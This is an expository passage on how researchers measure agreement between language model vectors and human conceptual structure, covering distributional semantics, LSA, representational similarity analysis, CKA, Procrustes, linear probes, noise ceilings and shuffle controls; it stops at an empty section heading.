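# Agreement between language model representations and human conceptual structure

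## Language model representations and human concepts: the two things compared

A large language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, turns text into vectors (ordered lists of numbers) and does all its computation on them. Psychologists have separately recorded how people organise their concepts, using similarity ratings, lists of the properties people name for a thing, word associations and recordings of brain activity. The model's vectors often match these records. If people judge a lion to be more like a tiger than like a banjo, and a model's vector for "lion" is also closer to its vector for "tiger" than to its vector for "banjo", the people and the model agree on that comparison. *Agreement* means any measured match of this kind, whatever produced it.

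Some of the interest in this comparison comes from psychology, because researchers with a model's files can read its vectors directly but can't observe a person's concepts that way. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) describes a long tradition of treating what neural networks learn as a proxy for what people learn. Other researchers care more about the models themselves and want to know whether a system that has only processed text could have concepts at all.

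### From text to vectors

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In the book's example, a model given "so long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", and very little to "of". Training consists of making such predictions over an enormous body of text and adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that govern its computations, so that the predictions improve. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from more than 15 trillion units of text. No one gives the model definitions, but it can better predict "flowers" after "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by" if its parameters somehow register that roses, dahlias and peonies are flowers.

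Language models process text as tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of one. Common English words are mostly single tokens, while the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy splits into 27.

In an earlier draft of the same textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe what happens next in a transformer, the standard design for language models. The model looks up each token in a table that holds one learned vector for every token in its vocabulary (512 numbers long in the original 2017 transformer), and adds information about the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of 12 to 96 or more layers. Each layer computes an update to every token's vector and adds it to that vector, which accumulates information from layer to layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

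Part of each update comes from attention, the operation that lets one token's vector draw on others. For the token at position *i*, an attention unit computes a weighted sum over that token and the ones before it:

*a*ᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ *v*ⱼ, for all *j* ≤ *i*

Here *v*ⱼ is a transformed copy of the vector at position *j*, and αᵢⱼ is the weight given to that position. To set the weights, the unit makes two more transformed copies, a "query" *q*ᵢ for the current token and a "key" *k*ⱼ for each candidate token. It multiplies the query by each key entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the square root of the number of entries in the key. It then converts the results into positive weights that sum to 1. Training determines all the transformations. Each layer runs several such units in parallel, followed by a small network that processes each token's vector separately.

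Here, *representation* means the vector that a model computes for a word, sentence or item at a given layer. A model with 48 layers has 49 such vectors for each token (the input, then the output of each layer), so a researcher studying the model's representation of *robin* has to choose among them. Some papers use the word more loosely. Studdiford and colleagues, for instance, asked 77 models which of two things was more similar to a third and fitted a space to the answers, without reading the models' internal vectors. This method has the advantage of treating models and people alike, but it measures a model's answers, which may differ from what its layers encode.

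### Static and contextual embeddings

Such a vector is also called an embedding, and embeddings existed before transformers. The best-known method is word2vec, which Google researchers published in 2013. *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning* (Grindrod, Porter and Hansen, 2024) describes one version, in which a small network learns to predict a missing word from its neighbours on both sides. If the vocabulary has 10,000 words and the network's middle layer has 300 units, each word has 300 connections into that layer. After training, the strengths of those connections are the word's vector. Two other widely used methods, GloVe and fastText, also give each word one fixed vector. These embeddings are called static because a word's vector doesn't change with context, so "bank" has the same 300 numbers in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans.

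In a transformer, "bank" also starts from one vector, but by the upper layers its vector includes information from the surrounding text. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate contextual embeddings with a chicken that didn't cross the road "because it was too tired" or "because it was too wide". "It" refers to the chicken in the first sentence and the road in the second. Most current models process text from left to right, though, so they compute the vector for "it" before reaching "tired" or "wide", and that vector is identical in the two sentences. Only the vectors of later words can differ. A similar problem arises when comparing models with human data. A word given to a model with no text before it gets a vector that no context has shaped, whereas a person reading the same word has a sense of what it probably means.

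### What psychologists mean by conceptual structure

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, describe a concept, much as psychologists usually do, as a mental representation that captures some regularity in the world, drops incidental detail, and lets a person deal with new cases. Conceptual structure is how a person's or a group's concepts relate to one another, including which are close together, which belong to the same category, and what dimensions they vary along.

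No instrument measures human conceptual structure directly. The oldest approach is to ask people. In SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people rated for similarity on a scale from 0 to 10, "vanish" and "disappear" score 9.8, "muscle" and "bone" 3.65, and "hole" and "agreement" 0.3. These ratings depend on how people interpret "similar". Coffee and a cup have almost no properties in common but belong to the same everyday event, so a rater who takes "similar" to mean "related" will score them high. In the 1950s, Charles Osgood and colleagues instead had people rate single words on scales, and reduced the ratings to three numbers now usually labelled valence (how pleasant), arousal (how intense) and dominance (how much in control). In one such set of ratings, "heartbreak" scores 2.5, 5.7 and 3.6. Jurafsky and Martin note that these numbers represent a word's meaning, or part of it, as a point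 in space.

Rating every pair becomes impractical as the list of concepts grows. THINGS, a database of 1,854 everyday objects with photographs, contains about 1.7 million pairs. Researchers have largely moved to triplet tasks, in which a person sees three items and picks the odd one out. For THINGS, 12,340 online participants gave 4.7 million such judgements, which cover less than 0.5% of the roughly 1.06 billion possible triplets. An algorithm fills in the rest by placing objects that people tended to group together near each other.

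The "human conceptual structure" in this case is therefore also a model, fitted to many people's choices about photographs. A different question or algorithm might produce a somewhat different structure from the same people, although Studdiford and colleagues found that two common versions of the triplet task gave comparable results. Brain recordings have the same problem. A scanner measures changes in blood flow while someone reads or looks at a picture, and connecting those changes with concepts requires another statistical model.

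### The distributional hypothesis

The reason to expect any match at all is an old idea about words. According to the distributional hypothesis, words that people use in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin show how it works with counts from Wikipedia. For each of four words, they counted how often certain other words appeared within four words on either side:

| | computer | data | result | pie | sugar |
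|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 2 | 8 | 9 | 442 | 25 |
| strawberry | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60 | 19 |
| digital | 1670 | 1683 | 85 | 5 | 4 |
| information | 3325 | 3982 | 378 | 5 | 13 |

Each row is a vector. Two vectors are usually compared by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The cosine ignores length, so it does not matter that Wikipedia mentions cherries near pies seven times as often as strawberries. Over these five columns, "cherry" and "strawberry" have a cosine of 0.97, while "cherry" and "digital" have one of 0.02. The calculation uses only the counts, not the fact that cherries and strawberries are fruit. The textbook's columns were picked by hand to make the point, and a real table would have tens of thousands of them, most filled with zeros.

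Boleda (2026), in the encyclopedia entry *Distributional Semantics*, interprets the hypothesis as a causal claim. Similar meanings lead people to use words in similar ways, so a procedure can infer meanings from usage. Grindrod and colleagues point out that some philosophers hold instead that usage determines meaning, but the practical expectation is the same on either view. People's knowledge of cherries shapes what they write about cherries, so any system that compresses enough of that writing should recover some of the structure of that knowledge. Facts about the world also shape both usage and concepts directly. "Cherry" and "strawberry" both occur near "pie" because people bake both fruits into pies, and a person's concepts of the two fruits reflect the same fact. A model and a person could therefore agree because both track the world, even if the model has learned nothing particular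 to minds.

We should therefore expect some agreement from any model trained on human text, and finding it in a large language model is not by itself a discovery about such models. Xu and colleagues compared models with people on the THINGS triplets, where guessing would be right a third of the time. Static fastText vectors matched people's choice of the odd one out in 43.5% of cases, and vectors from LLaMA3-70B, a far larger system, did so in 52.4%. One fixed vector per word was enough to give a little over half of the large model's advantage over guessing.

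### From Harris and Firth to latent semantic analysis

Papers routinely credit the distributional hypothesis to two linguists of the 1950s, the American Zellig Harris and the British J. R. Firth, whose line "You shall know a word by the company it keeps" is often quoted. Brunila and LaViolette (2022) reread the original works in *What company do words keep?* and found that the two men held quite different views, neither of which amounts to a theory of concepts. Harris observed that "oculist" and "eye-doctor" occur in almost the same environments, while "oculist" and "lawyer" share only some, and that the difference in meaning corresponds roughly to the difference in environment. But he wanted a science of linguistic form that didn't depend on psychology, and he denied that language corresponds one to one with any independently discoverable structure of meaning. He gave the counterexample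 of "bumped into a pole", which can be said after a minor accident or after a chance meeting with someone Polish. Firth regarded a word's habitual companions as one mode of meaning among several, and insisted on studying words together with the situation in which they are used, including the people and objects present, most of which a text corpus leaves out.

Latent semantic analysis (LSA) began as a method for searching documents. In *A Solution to Plato's Problem*, Landauer and Dumais (1997) proposed it as an account of how people learn what words mean. They wanted to explain how children learn vocabulary so quickly. They estimated that a seventh grader gains 10 to 15 words a day, far more than the child seems able to learn from that day's reading.

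LSA starts from a table of counts. Landauer and Dumais took 4.6 million words from an encyclopedia for young students and counted how often each of 60,768 words occurred in each of 30,473 passages, ignoring word order. They replaced each count with its logarithm (after adding 1) and divided by a measure of how evenly the word was spread over passages, so that words found everywhere counted for less. Then they applied singular value decomposition, which approximates a large table with far fewer dimensions, and kept about 300 dimensions, so each word became a vector of about 300 numbers.

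The method gets its power from reducing the number of dimensions, which the paper explains with an example. Jack tells Jill by telephone that he estimates house A is 5 units from B and 5 from C, and that B and C are 8 apart. Jill draws a triangle. When Jack adds that all three houses stand on one straight road, Jill knows the estimates must be off, because the longest distance has to equal the sum of the other two, and she corrects them to 4.5, 4.5 and 9. Similarly, fitting many rough estimates into a space with the right number of dimensions allows each to be corrected using the others. Near-synonyms such as "overweight" and "corpulent" seldom appear in the same passage, so direct counts make them look unrelated. They can still be close together in the reduced space because they occur in passages that are otherwise similar.

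Landauer and Dumais tested LSA on 80 synonym questions from the TOEFL, the English exam for foreign applicants to American colleges. LSA chose whichever of four options had the highest cosine with the target word and scored 64.4%, while applicants from non-English-speaking countries averaged 64.5%. After a correction for guessing, LSA scored 52.5%, compared with 16% without dimension reduction and 13% with only two or three dimensions. It also tended moderately towards the same wrong answers as the applicants, with a correlation of 0.44. The similarity between LSA's score and the applicants' calls for some caution because the applicants were second-language learners and the number of dimensions used for the 64.4% score was chosen after trying many on the same 80 questions, although performance was good over a fairly broad range around 300. The difference between 16% and 52.5% is harder to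 attribute to luck, and it shows that ordinary text contains much more information about similarity of meaning than direct co-occurrence reveals.

Landauer and Dumais let readers choose between two conclusions. The cautious one was that usage alone carries a substantial part of the information needed to answer vocabulary questions. The radical one was that people acquire knowledge by some process with roughly the same effect as LSA. They said the test scores could not establish the radical conclusion, because a model might solve the same problem as a person, from the same data, in a different way.

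Transformers have since replaced LSA and, unlike LSA, use word order and context. Grindrod and colleagues argue that transformers are still fundamentally distributional models, because the vectors they build on come from how words are distributed over a large body of text. The additional training that turns a model into a chatbot, often using human ratings of its answers, departs somewhat from this distributional approach.

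### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Reports of agreement tend to shift between three claims of quite different strength. The weakest is that one can predict human data from a model's vectors. A stronger claim is that concepts stand in the same relations to one another in the model as they do in people. The strongest is that the model has the concept that people have.

A model's vectors can predict human ratings even when the distances between the vectors don't match the distances between the ratings. Suppose ten of the several thousand numbers in a model's vector for an animal track the animal's size, and the rest track topic, grammar and spelling. A linear probe, which is a regression fitted to the vectors, can use those ten numbers to predict people's size ratings very well. But the distances between whole vectors would hardly reflect size, so representational similarity analysis,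 which compares the model's distances with the human ones, would show a poor match.

A system can also share the structure of human concepts without having those concepts. The mileage table in a road atlas has nearly the same structure as a lorry driver's knowledge of the distances between towns, but nobody would say the table has a concept of Leeds. Philosophers dispute what else is needed, and some require perceptual contact with things or the ability to refer to a particular one. It is also not obvious that having a concept requires the same structure. A vet and a six-year-old both have the concept of a cow, but they presumably relate it to similar concepts rather differently.

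The study by Xu and colleagues shows how easily claims about prediction, shape and possession can be conflated. They gave models descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite", took the vector from which the model produced "moon", and compared many such vectors with human similarity judgements and brain activity. The results concern prediction and, for the similarity judgements, shape. The most striking structural figure in the paper, a correlation of 0.97, compares LLaMA3-70B with itself, matching the structure it formed after seeing 24 worked examples against the one it formed after seeing 120. Yet Xu and colleagues open by asking whether models develop concepts like ours, and conclude that "human-like conceptual representations can emerge purely from language prediction". A reader could take that as a claim about shape, which the human comparisons partly support, or about possession,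 which they do not settle.

Evidence for one of these claims may not settle the next, so each needs its own test. The following sections discuss the claims in order, starting with how researchers extract the two structures and score how well they match.

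## Extracting two structures and scoring their match

To compare a model with people, a researcher has to pick the concepts, extract a structure from the model, choose a measure and allow for noise in the human data. Papers tend to discuss the measure at length and the other choices briefly, although those choices can change the result just as much.

### Choosing the items

Human judgements cost far more to collect than model vectors, so most studies start from a list of items for which human data already exist. Studdiford and colleagues chose 128 of the 1,854 THINGS objects, such as "badger", "baklava" and "chainsaw", that varied in familiarity, size, animacy and whether they are artificial. The full list gave nearly the same results, and they repeated the analysis on 213 emotion words.

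Such checks matter because the choice of items can outweigh the effect under study. The most direct evidence comes from speech, where researchers can measure the acoustic layout of vowels from the sound without consulting any model. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, compared 27 representations of speech with that layout. Trained speech models matched it better than simple spectral measurements did, by about 0.05 on a scale with a maximum of 1. But two analysts who each drew five English vowel categories at random would report advantages that differed by 0.15 on average. The number of categories made no measurable difference to the average advantage. No comparable independent measurement exists for word meanings, so the size of the problem there is unknown, but there is no obvious reason it would be limited to vowels.

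The match score also depends on how finely the items are divided. When Khaous and Wisniewski merged 28 English vowel categories into 12, the scores of the six weakest representations rose by 0.12, while those of the six strongest rose by only 0.03. Word lists would probably show a similar effect. If half the list is animals and half is vehicles, a model can score well by separating the two groups, even if it can hardly tell a badger from a hyena.

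### Asking the model or reading its activations

Researchers can extract a structure from a model by giving it the human task as a prompt, as Studdiford and colleagues did with their triplet questions. They put 35,000 of these questions to each model and placed the 128 concepts in a 30-dimensional space that fitted the answers. This treated people and models alike, and it spared the researchers from choosing which activations (internal vectors) to read. No general method exists for finding the layers that hold knowledge of concepts across dozens of differently built models. Prompting is also the only option when a company doesn't release a model's files. But a low score may reflect trouble with the instructions or the wording of the question rather than a different organisation of concepts.

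Reading activations avoids that problem and is the only direct test of a claim about what a layer encodes. It requires several further choices, starting with which layer to read. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) compared vectors for colour descriptions such as "dark green" with a standard map of how similar colours look. In Mistral-7B, a small open model, the match fell from 0.22 at the input layer to 0.05 at the last layer. The input layer is the table of token vectors, so the match was best before the model had combined any words.

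Reporting only the best layer's score favors models with many layers, because a model with 48 layers provides 49 scores to choose from, while a static embedding provides one. Khaous and Wisniewski estimated that this selection accounted for 46% of the margin by which many-layered speech models beat simple baselines. One solution is to choose the layer on part of the data and report its score on the rest, as *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) does in comparing models with brain scans. Another is to fix the depth in advance, for example by taking the middle layer of every model.

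A description like "dark green" has at least two tokens, and the researcher needs one vector. Mean pooling averages the vectors of all the tokens. Last-token pooling keeps only the final one, which in a left-to-right model is the only vector that can draw on the whole phrase. The same vector also has to serve the prediction of whatever comes next, so position and formatting can affect it strongly. Loyola and colleagues found that the choice decided which model looked best. These are the highest scores they found across layers:

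| Model | Mean pooling | Last token |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.19 | 0.23 |

They recommend either averaging the vectors (mean pooling) or taking the largest value in each dimension. The two methods gave similar results. The choice of pooling method also affects how well a model's vectors predict brain recordings.

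Finally, researchers must choose whether to give the model the word alone or in surrounding text. "Bat" on its own could be an animal or a piece of sports equipment. A sentence such as "A bat is a kind of animal" settles the sense but also tells the model the category, which may be what the study is testing. Averaging a word's vectors over many ordinary sentences avoids that, but blends its senses in proportion to how often each occurs in those sentences. The best guide is probably what the human participants saw. If they judged photographs of the animal, the model's text should at least make clear that the animal is meant.

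### Representational similarity analysis

Suppose the model has a vector of 4,096 numbers for each concept, and the human data consist of similarity ratings. The two can't be correlated directly because no number in the vector corresponds to anything in the ratings. Neuroscientists had the same problem when matching the units of a computer model with the channels of a brain recording, and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed a solution in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008). Their method, RSA, compares the distances between items instead of the items' coordinates.

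The researcher computes the distance between every pair of items in the model, does the same for the human data, and correlates the two lists:

RSA = ρ(*d*ᵐᵒᵈᵉˡ, *d*ʰᵘᵐᵃⁿ)

With *n* items, each list has *m* = *n*(*n* − 1)/2 distances, so 128 concepts give 8,128. The correlation ρ is usually Spearman's, which uses only the rank order of the distances. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend ranks because there is seldom reason to think that distances in one system are proportional to distances in the other. If no two distances are equal, and δₖ is the difference between the two ranks of pair *k*, then

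ρ = 1 − 6 Σ δₖ² / (*m*(*m*² − 1))

Take four items, dog, cat, car and truck, which make six pairs. Rank 1 is the closest pair:

| Pair | Human rank | Model rank | δ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog–cat | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| car–truck | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| dog–truck | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| dog–car | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| cat–truck | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| cat–car | 6 | 3 | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 20, so ρ = 1 − 120/210 = 0.43, a moderate correlation. The positive score comes entirely from the model placing dog near cat and car near truck. The model orders the four pairs that cross from animals to vehicles exactly backwards, so the correlation on those four alone is −1. A model that encoded only the difference between animals and vehicles, with one distance for all pairs within a category and a larger one for all pairs across categories, would score 0.83.

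A high RSA score on a mixed list of concepts may therefore show only that the model gets the broad categories right. One remedy is to report the correlation within categories as well. Another is to replace Spearman's correlation with Kendall's τ_A, which is the number of pairs of distances that the two systems order the same way, minus the number they order oppositely, divided by the total number of pairs. On this measure the backwards model scores 0.20 and the category-only model 0.53. τ_A has the advantage that ties add nothing to the score, whereas under Spearman's correlation a model that predicts ties can score higher than one that predicts a detailed order and gets some of it wrong. In a simulation by Nili and colleagues, where the correct structure was known, Spearman's correlation ranked two purely categorical models above the correct one, but τ_A did not.

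RSA works with any human data that yield distances, including plain ratings, and requires no fitting. But it counts every direction in which the model's vectors vary, relevant or not, so a few directions with large values that track word frequency or punctuation can outweigh the rest. The score also depends on the distance formula. Cosine distance ignores vector length, unlike Euclidean (straight-line) distance. A third common choice, one minus the correlation between two vectors, depends on the choice of axes, so rotating the whole space can change the score.

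### CKA and Procrustes R²

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares tables of dot products instead of distances. (A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results.) Let *X* be a table with one row per item holding the model's vectors, and *Y* a table with the same rows holding the human ones, with the average of each column subtracted. The usual linear version, which Simon Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019, is

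CKA = ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This equals the cosine between the two tables of dot products, *XX*ᵀ and *YY*ᵀ, and runs from 0 to 1.

Dot products grow with vector length, so CKA gives most weight to the directions in which items differ most. This helps if the largest differences are the meaningful ones. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) applies both measures to the same brain data. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.91 across brain regions, but CKA gave relatively higher scores to a region involved in recognising objects and lower ones to the early visual areas.

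CKA has a serious flaw when the vectors have many more dimensions than there are items, which is normal in this field. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for the score of two unrelated tables of random numbers, with *N* items and *P*₁ and *P*₂ dimensions:

CKA ≈ *P*₁*P*₂ / √((*P*₁² + (*N* + 1)*P*₁)(*P*₂² + (*N* + 1)*P*₂))

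For 128 words, a model with 4,096 dimensions and a brain region with 1,000 measurement points, the uncorrected CKA score for unrelated data is 0.93. The score is inflated because the tables include each item's dot product with itself, which is large in both systems whatever the items are. RSA avoids this problem by leaving out the comparison of an item with itself. A debiased version of CKA corrects it and gives about 0 for unrelated data. An uncorrected CKA score from a study with few items and long vectors is very little evidence of a match on its own.

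Procrustes analysis, named after the innkeeper in Greek myth who made his guests fit the bed, lays one set of points over the other. It looks for the rotation or reflection *Q* and the single scaling factor *s* that bring the model's points as close as possible to the human ones. With both tables centred as before,

*R*² = 1 − min ‖*Y* − *sXQ*‖² / ‖*Y*‖²

so *R*² is the share of the variation in the human space that the rotated model space accounts for. Because the method matches individual points, it also shows which concepts are out of place. Studdiford and colleagues used it as their main measure.

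The two spaces need the same number of dimensions. Studdiford and colleagues ensured this by fitting a 30-dimensional space to each model's answers. Otherwise, as *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) describes, a researcher can reduce both spaces to their main directions of variation, which discards information, or pad the smaller one with zeros. A rotation in 30 dimensions has 435 adjustable numbers, and the usual procedure fits them to the same items it then scores, so the score expected by chance is above zero. Two unrelated clouds of 128 random points in 30 dimensions would get an *R*² of about 0.16.

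These three measures often agree. Studdiford and colleagues report that the measures were highly correlated across their models. In the speech study by Khaous and Wisniewski, they ranked all 27 representations almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.97, but excluding the deliberately poor controls lowered the correlations to between 0.78 and 0.91. The choice of measure therefore matters little for separating good models from very poor ones, but somewhat more for ranking the good ones.

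### Linear probes and encoding models

A linear probe makes a weaker demand. It tests whether some weighted sum of the numbers in a model's vector predicts a human or physical variable, such as people's ratings of how dangerous an animal is:

*ŷ*ᵢ = *w* · *x*ᵢ + *b*

Here *x*ᵢ is the model's vector for item *i*, *ŷ*ᵢ is the predicted rating, and fitting sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The fit can rely on a small part of the vector, as in the earlier example of animal sizes, so a probe can show that information is present in an easily readable form but not that the two spaces have the same shape. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that a high linear CKA implies a high Procrustes score and a high regression score. The converse doesn't hold.

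This freedom is dangerous. With 4,096 weights and 128 concepts, a regression can fit any ratings perfectly, including random numbers. Two precautions are standard. Ridge regression penalises large weights, choosing *w* and *b* to minimise

Σ (*y*ᵢ − *w* · *x*ᵢ − *b*)² + λ‖*w*‖²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. And cross-validation scores the probe only on items it wasn't fitted to. In five-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the items into five parts, fits the probe on four, predicts the fifth, and repeats this until every part has had its turn. The score is often

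*R*² = 1 − Σ (*y*ᵢ − *ŷ*ᵢ)² / Σ (*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)²

where *ȳ* is the average rating. It falls below zero if the predictions are worse than simply guessing the average. Choosing λ, the layer or the pooling method is part of the fitting, so it has to happen without looking at the items kept for the test. The split matters too. If "lion" is among the fitted items and "tiger" among the tested ones, a probe can succeed by copying from a near neighbour, and holding out whole categories is a harder test.

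An encoding model is the same kind of regression with brain responses as the target. A scanner divides the brain into voxels, small cubes of tissue, and records a response in each while a person reads or listens. The researcher gives the same language to the model and fits a separate set of weights for every voxel:

*B̂* = *XW*

where *X* holds the model's vectors, *W* has one column of weights per voxel, and *B̂* is the table of predicted responses. The fit's accuracy on held-out language, averaged over voxels, is the brain score. Nili and colleagues compare this approach with RSA. Fitting each voxel separately produces a map of where in the brain the predictions work, but needs extra data for the fitting. RSA needs none and describes a region as a whole, so it loses the map.

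The measures differ mainly in how much the fit may change the model's space:

| Measure | What the researcher fits | Changes to the model's vectors that do not affect the score |
|---|---|---|
| RSA, Euclidean distance | Nothing | Rotating, reflecting, shifting or uniformly scaling the space |
| Linear CKA | Nothing | The same |
| Procrustes *R*² | One rotation, one scale, one shift | The same |
| Linear probe | One weight per dimension | Also stretching or skewing the space, apart from the effect of the penalty |
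| Encoding model | One weight per dimension for every voxel | The same as for a linear probe |

For a model with 4,096 dimensions and a recording of 1,000 voxels, the last row works out to about four million weights. A correlation of 0.4 from RSA is therefore not comparable to a correlation of 0.4 from an encoding model.

### The noise ceiling

Human data are noisy, so even a perfect model of people's concepts would not score 1. The noise ceiling is the highest score that the reliability of the data allows. To estimate it, a researcher can split the participants into two random halves, work out the structure for each half, and correlate the two. Each half has only half the data, so this correlation, *r*, understates the reliability of the full set. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for that:

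reliability = 2*r* / (1 + *r*)

If the halves correlate at 0.60, the reliability is 0.75. In theory, a perfect model would then reach an *R*² of 0.75, or a correlation of √0.75 = 0.87. A model that correlates with the human data at 0.52 reaches 60% of that ceiling (0.52 / 0.87). It is easy to divide by 0.75 by mistake, which would give 69%.

Nili and colleagues estimate the ceiling differently, for studies that compare a model with each person separately and average the results. They correlate each person's distances with the group average. This gives an upper estimate, slightly too high because the average includes that person's own data. Leaving the person out of the average gives a lower estimate. If the best model scores below this range, there is still something to explain. If it reaches the range but the ceiling is low, the study needs better data before it can find further faults in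 the model.

Dividing by the ceiling makes it fairer to compare results from different datasets, but it can also make a weak result look strong. A raw correlation of 0.10 under a ceiling of 0.15 becomes 67%, and a small error in the ceiling would change that figure a lot, so a paper should report the raw correlation as well as the percentage. A high ceiling doesn't guarantee good data. Khaous and Wisniewski point out that a systematic error appears in both halves of the data and so doesn't change the reliability. If every participant took "similar" to mean "related", the two halves would correlate highly, but the ratings would measure relatedness instead of similarity.

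### Same answers, different verdicts

*Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the result can depend on the measure. In the study, 211 students and four older models rated 240 sentences on 40 questions, such as whether a sentence was sarcastic or concerning. The sentences included idioms ("Just bite the bullet"), jokes, sarcasm, Gen Z slang and plain statements. The models did the task twice, the second time with stricter instructions. The first comparison averaged the ratings within each type of sentence and correlated the model's 40 averages with the human ones. The second was RSA, with each sentence's 40 ratings as its vector.

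| Model | Ratings, first prompt | Ratings, second prompt | RSA, first prompt | RSA, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.19 |

Mistral's average ratings are about as human-like as Gemma's, but its RSA scores are clearly lower. With the first prompt, its RSA score is level with that of Llama, whose ratings matched people's far less well. Most of the scores are lower under RSA, although Llama's first result is higher. Bollepally and colleagues conclude that similar outputs can come from different underlying representations.

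That claim goes further than the data allow, because the vectors in this RSA are the models' answers, not their activations. Both comparisons measure output, but at different levels of detail. Averaging over many idioms cancels out a model's mistakes about particular ones, but those mistakes still affect the distances between individual sentences. Slightly erratic ratings would also tend to lower a model's score on the distance comparison, even if it organised the sentences just as people do.

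The paper gives two different ranges for the correlation between distances from two halves of the participants, 0.95 to 1.00 in one passage and 0.75 to 0.85 in another. After applying the Spearman–Brown correction and taking the square root, both ranges give a noise ceiling, the highest correlation the human data allow a model to reach, between 0.93 and 1.00. GPT-4's correlation of 0.64 is about two thirds of the ceiling with either range.

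## Controls that show what a score depends on

The noise ceiling gives the top of the scale, but the bottom isn't always zero. With uncorrected CKA, a model whose representations are unrelated to people's can score above 0.9. Researchers can test what a score depends on by removing one factor at a time, such as the pairing with the human data or the model's training, and recomputing the score. If the score hardly changes, it depends little on that factor.

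### Shuffling the human data

The cheapest control assigns the human data to the wrong items. The researcher gives the badger's similarity ratings to baklava, baklava's to the chainsaw, and so on at random, and recomputes the score. Both sets of data keep their size, dimensions and noise, and lose only the information about which human record belongs to which model vector. A few hundred shuffles give the range of scores to expect without any correspondence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, compute a p-value from them:

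*p* = (1 + number of shuffles scoring at least as high as the real data) / (1 + number of shuffles)

With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible *p* is 1/201, or about 0.005. The score is also rescaled to start from chance. If τ is the score that only 5% of shuffles exceed, and the maximum is 1, a raw score *s* above τ becomes (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), and anything lower becomes zero. For example, if τ is 0.25, a raw score of 0.40 becomes 0.20. Rescaling makes models easier to compare, since wider networks tend to get higher chance scores.

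Researchers have to repeat the whole analysis after each shuffle. If they report the best of 48 layers, they should also take the best of 48 layers after every shuffle. Gröger and colleagues found that correcting each layer separately and then picking the best one still inflates the result.

Murphy and colleagues compared two image-recognition networks with brain responses to the THINGS photographs. For recordings of the brain's magnetic field, uncorrected CKA was the same whether or not they had shuffled the responses. For fMRI, which measures blood flow, the correct order scored only slightly higher. Debiased CKA fell to zero for shuffled data, and only the unshuffled fMRI data kept a small positive score. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that shuffling can even raise an uncorrected CKA score.

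For a probe or an encoding model, the cross-validated *R*² on shuffled data should be around zero or below. A clearly positive value means that information about the test items has leaked into the fitting. (Shuffling the human data is different from randomly dividing neighbouring sentences between the fitting and test sets, a practice that can inflate brain scores.)

Passing this control shows only that some correspondence exists. A model that encoded only the difference between animals and vehicles would pass easily. To test for finer distinctions, researchers can shuffle within categories, swapping the badger's ratings with the hyena's but not with the lorry's.

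### Training toward shuffled brain data

Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, applied the control to models trained to resemble the brain. Rahbar started with three models from Pythia, a family of open language models of several sizes trained on the same text, and trained them further on 627 sentences that people had read in a scanner. The models were trained both to predict the next word and to raise the CKA between one layer's sentence vectors and the brain responses to the same sentences.

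When the smallest model was also trained to match brain responses, its CKA with those responses reached 0.337, compared with 0.095 after the same training without this second objective. The score was 62% of the noise ceiling of 0.54. Copies trained toward brain responses shuffled across sentences scored 0.31 against the real responses, and so did copies trained toward random numbers. The correct pairing of sentences and responses therefore added only 0.028 in the smallest model, and 0.068 and 0.064 in the two larger ones. These gains were consistent across repeated runs, so the models did learn something specific to the brain data, but it accounted for a small part of the score. The correct pairing also brought no detectable improvement on a test of grammar.

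All these scores come from the sentences the models trained on, so they measure how far training moved the models' vectors but not whether the match would hold for new sentences. The comparison between real and shuffled targets is still fair because Rahbar scored every model the same way.

Training toward the wrong brain responses brought models closer to the right ones, likely because the models trained on 16 sentences at a time, while the brain data had 128 dimensions of roughly equal variance. Sixteen points scattered over that many dimensions are all about the same distance apart. A model can therefore raise its score by spreading its sentence vectors out evenly, regardless of which response belongs to which sentence, and the real brain data have that same even spread.

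### The *k*/*n* baseline

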